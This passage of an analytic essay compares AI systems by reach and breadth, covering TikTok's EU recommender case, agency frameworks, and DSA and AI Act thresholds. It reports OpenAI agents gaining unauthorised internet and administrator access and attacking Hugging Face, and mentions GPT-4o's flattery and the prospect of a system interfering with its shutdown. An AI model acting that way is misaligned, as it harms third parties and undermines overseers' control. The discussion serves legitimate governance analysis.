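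A wide range of actions achieves little without the ability to plan. A smart-home hub can lock doors, adjust the heating, play music and start the washing machine, but it only follows its owner's instructions. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, plans far better but can only place stones on a board. Counting a system's tools can therefore exaggerate its power if it cannot combine them to reach a goal, just as counting a feed's slates can.

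### Whether owners change the rule

A ranking algorithm can have a large effect on a few things, such as how long people watch, but it cannot stop its owner from editing the ranking rule. X gave replies more weight by changing a number, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. On this argument, the harm from a feed can last only as long as its owner allows, though that may be years.

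TikTok may be an example. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the app's recommender violates the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission objects to what it calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed the risks properly or introduced adequate safeguards.

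Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok had made some changes, which the European Commission considered ineffective. The Commission also found that pressing the "not interested" button may not be enough to change what the feed shows. It suggested that TikTok give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos.

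If the Commission is right, TikTok knew about some of the risks and could have changed its rule at any time, but did not do enough. Its income is a likely reason. The recommender uses viewing time as a signal of what keeps people watching, and Martin quotes an official who said the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok disputes the findings. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* quotes the company as calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying that it gives users direct control over what they see. The Commission has not made a final decision, and its statement that repeated exposure "may have serious negative effects" does not estimate how many people the feed has harmed.

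A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why a company might prefer to wait. A safer ranking rule would reduce a platform's income of €30 billion a year by 3%, or €0.9 billion. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €1.8 billion. The investigation of TikTok began in February 2024 and took 33 months to reach this preliminary finding, so the platform expects at least three years to pass before any fine. Over three years, the safer rule would cost €2.7 billion, so the platform would lose less by waiting even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine. If the rule reduced income by only 1%, it would cost €0.9 billion over those three years and would be worth adopting if the chance of the maximum fine was above one half.

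The calculation leaves out bad publicity, repeated fines and lawsuits. In September 2026, TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits for teenagers. A safer rule may also cost companies less than they fear, because the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely changed the time people spent on the platforms.

An owner may also be slow to correct a harm because they haven't noticed it. Chan and colleagues point out that a low-stakes system can cause lasting damage through many decisions that each seem unimportant. They cite reporting that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A recommended rent is a very narrow kind of output, and nobody could see the problem from a single recommendation.

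Owners of broad systems can also be slow to act on warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team noticed the access.

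The two cases differ, however, in what can happen during the delay. After 33 months of investigation, TikTok can still change its rule as easily as before. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters before the company stopped them. OpenAI remained able to intervene, so the incident does not show that a broad system can escape its owner's control. But a system that can alter its owner's computers could in principle interfere with the means of stopping it, which a system that only arranges posts could not do directly.

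A profitable ranking rule can last because its owner defends it. For users, the result may be the same as if nobody could change the rule, but the problem is easier to fix. A regulator, a court or a new owner only has to make the company change the rule, and the software will do nothing to prevent it.

### One system in each cell

Reach and breadth can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

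| | Few kinds of action | Many kinds of action |
|---|---|---|
| Small reach | AlphaGo, which places stones in a game against one opponent | OpenAI's agents in July 2026, about 700 of which attacked Hugging Face |
| Large reach | Facebook's feed, on a service with almost three billion users in 2023 | ChatGPT with tools, on a service with about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 |

AlphaGo also shows that the number of options an algorithm has is a poor measure of its impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, but AlphaGo can change only the result of a game.

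The table does not rank the systems by how much harm they have done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained limited private data, and a feed could easily have done more total damage through slight effects on billions of people. But a feed could not have carried out the attack, which took the agents only days.

ChatGPT's position in the table has changed as OpenAI has added tools. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that plug-ins already let it work with other services, including Gmail and a web browser. But the figure of 500 million people counts everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, and many of them may only have asked questions. When a system can take several kinds of action, its reach has to be measured separately for each kind.

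For example, a chatbot might answer questions for 500 million people, read email for 50 million and make purchases for five million. A faulty update that affected one in a thousand users of each function would cause 500,000 wrong answers, 50,000 misread inboxes and 5,000 unwanted purchases.

Correlated errors are also more dangerous when a system both reaches many people and can do many things. GPT-4o's flattery could affect what people did only if they acted on it. A system with a similar fault and access to its users' bank accounts could make the same mistaken payment many times before any user could refuse.

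### Frameworks for agentic systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify AI agents by four properties that people tend to confuse, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity increases when a system has to break its goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks and subjects that a system can handle.

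| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the highest efficacy in the table but lower generality than either chatbot. Driving is a narrow task, but mistakes on the road can kill people. Generality is also different from the range of actions a system can take. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost any subject, which gives it a generality of 3, but it could only produce text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same generality and could also operate a computer, which is part of why its efficacy is higher.

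Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how important that environment is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as a grid, which one can reduce to a sum. A system scores 1, 2 or 3 for limited, intermediate or comprehensive impact. It scores another 1 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the outside world only through people, and 3 if it acts physically. Then

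efficacy = impact score + environment score − 1

except that a system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0. The Waymo car scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

A feed acts through people, so its environment score is 2. Its impact score is harder to decide, because the description of limited impact includes a small set of actions and temporary effects, while the description of intermediate impact includes changes that persist. A feed has a small set of actions, but switching on X's algorithm led people to follow accounts that kept appearing in their chronological feeds. The feed's efficacy could therefore be 2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, or 3, the same as Claude with tools.

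The grid does not include the number of users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize that this number matters, saying that adding agents to services with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy". But there are only five levels above zero, so going from a thousand users to 500 million can raise a system by only a few levels. They call the grid a rough guide and suggest that adding scale and reversibility might improve it.

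They also argue that highly specialised agents are unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. This is close to the narrow-action explanation, and feeds are the most obvious challenge to it. If the leaked accounts of Facebook's 2018 ranking change are accurate, one narrow system changed what both publishers and political parties produced.

The framework of Chan and colleagues concerns how much a system does without human guidance. They associate greater agency with four characteristics:

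- underspecification, when people set a goal without specifying how to achieve it
- directness of impact, when the system acts without a person in between
- goal-directedness, when the system behaves as if it had a measurable objective
- long-term planning, when its decisions depend on each other over time

A search engine has little agency in a literature review because the user chooses the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A system that could take a topic and produce the review would have more agency.

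A feed scores fairly high on this list. The company chooses a metric but not the individual posts, nobody approves each set of posts, and the software optimizes for a measurable target. The simplest feeds do not plan, but Chan and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta have used recommenders based on reinforcement learning. A system can therefore have considerable agency with only one kind of action. A feed scores lowest on directness, because it places posts directly but affects votes only through voters.

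Neither breadth nor reach is among the four characteristics. Chan and colleagues discuss reach separately, arguing that the size of social media platforms justifies caution even though evidence of harm is mixed. This separation helps explain how a feed can have very large effects without being unusually agentic.

Both frameworks describe one system at a time. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 21 scholarly works, also lists the ability to coordinate with other agents as an attribute of agentic AI. The Hugging Face incident suggests that coordination deserves separate attention. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a profile of any one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

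### Where EU law draws the line

The Digital Services Act uses reach to decide which online platforms and search engines have extra duties to manage systemic risks. Under Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these duties apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU and that the Commission designates as very large. The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Companies must update their user numbers at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA*, a guide to the rules for very large services.

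The number of users is easy to check, but it measures only part of a service's reach. A service that 50 million people use for one minute a month is above the threshold, while one that 40 million people use for an hour a day is below it, despite having 1,440 times as much total use in a 30-day month. The threshold also doesn't measure the effect on each person, so a smaller service that severely harms vulnerable teenagers would not have the extra duties. In the TikTok case, the company had enough users to fall under those duties, but the Commission still had to examine the feed's design and its possible effects on mental health.

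The user threshold would also miss most systems that can do many things but reach few people. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not an online platform or a search engine, and the model that drove the attack had no public users.

The EU's AI Act uses a combination of capability, computing power and reach to decide which general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk" and must follow additional rules. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model enters this category if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

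The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model as

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The number of users and the available tools don't affect this calculation.

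The Commission can designate models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives examples, including the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. In guidance on AI agents, the AI Act Service Desk says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the computing threshold because of its breadth or reach, but it has to make an overall assessment in each case.

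The AI Act's test would miss a ranked feed whose software only predicts engagement and sorts posts, because such a ranker is not a general-purpose model, even if it serves three billion people. The test also classifies models, but the danger often depends on what a company connects to them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have very different profiles with different tools and in different environments. A model that only answers questions may become much more consequential when a customer gives it access to a payment system, even though the amount of computation used to train it stays the same.

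The computing threshold will become a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary. Counting business and end users can also mislead. It would have suggested almost no reach for the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI intended that model only for internal research. Evaluating the model's capabilities would have been more informative.

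Some systems could fall outside both automatic thresholds. Suppose 10,000 companies let an agent pay their suppliers, and its underlying model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The agent is not an online platform or a search engine, and the model is below the computing threshold. Unless an evaluation found high-impact capabilities, the extra rules for systemic risk would apply only if the Commission designated the model. To find such cases, regulators could require providers to report how many customers use each kind of action, much as large platforms already report their monthly users.
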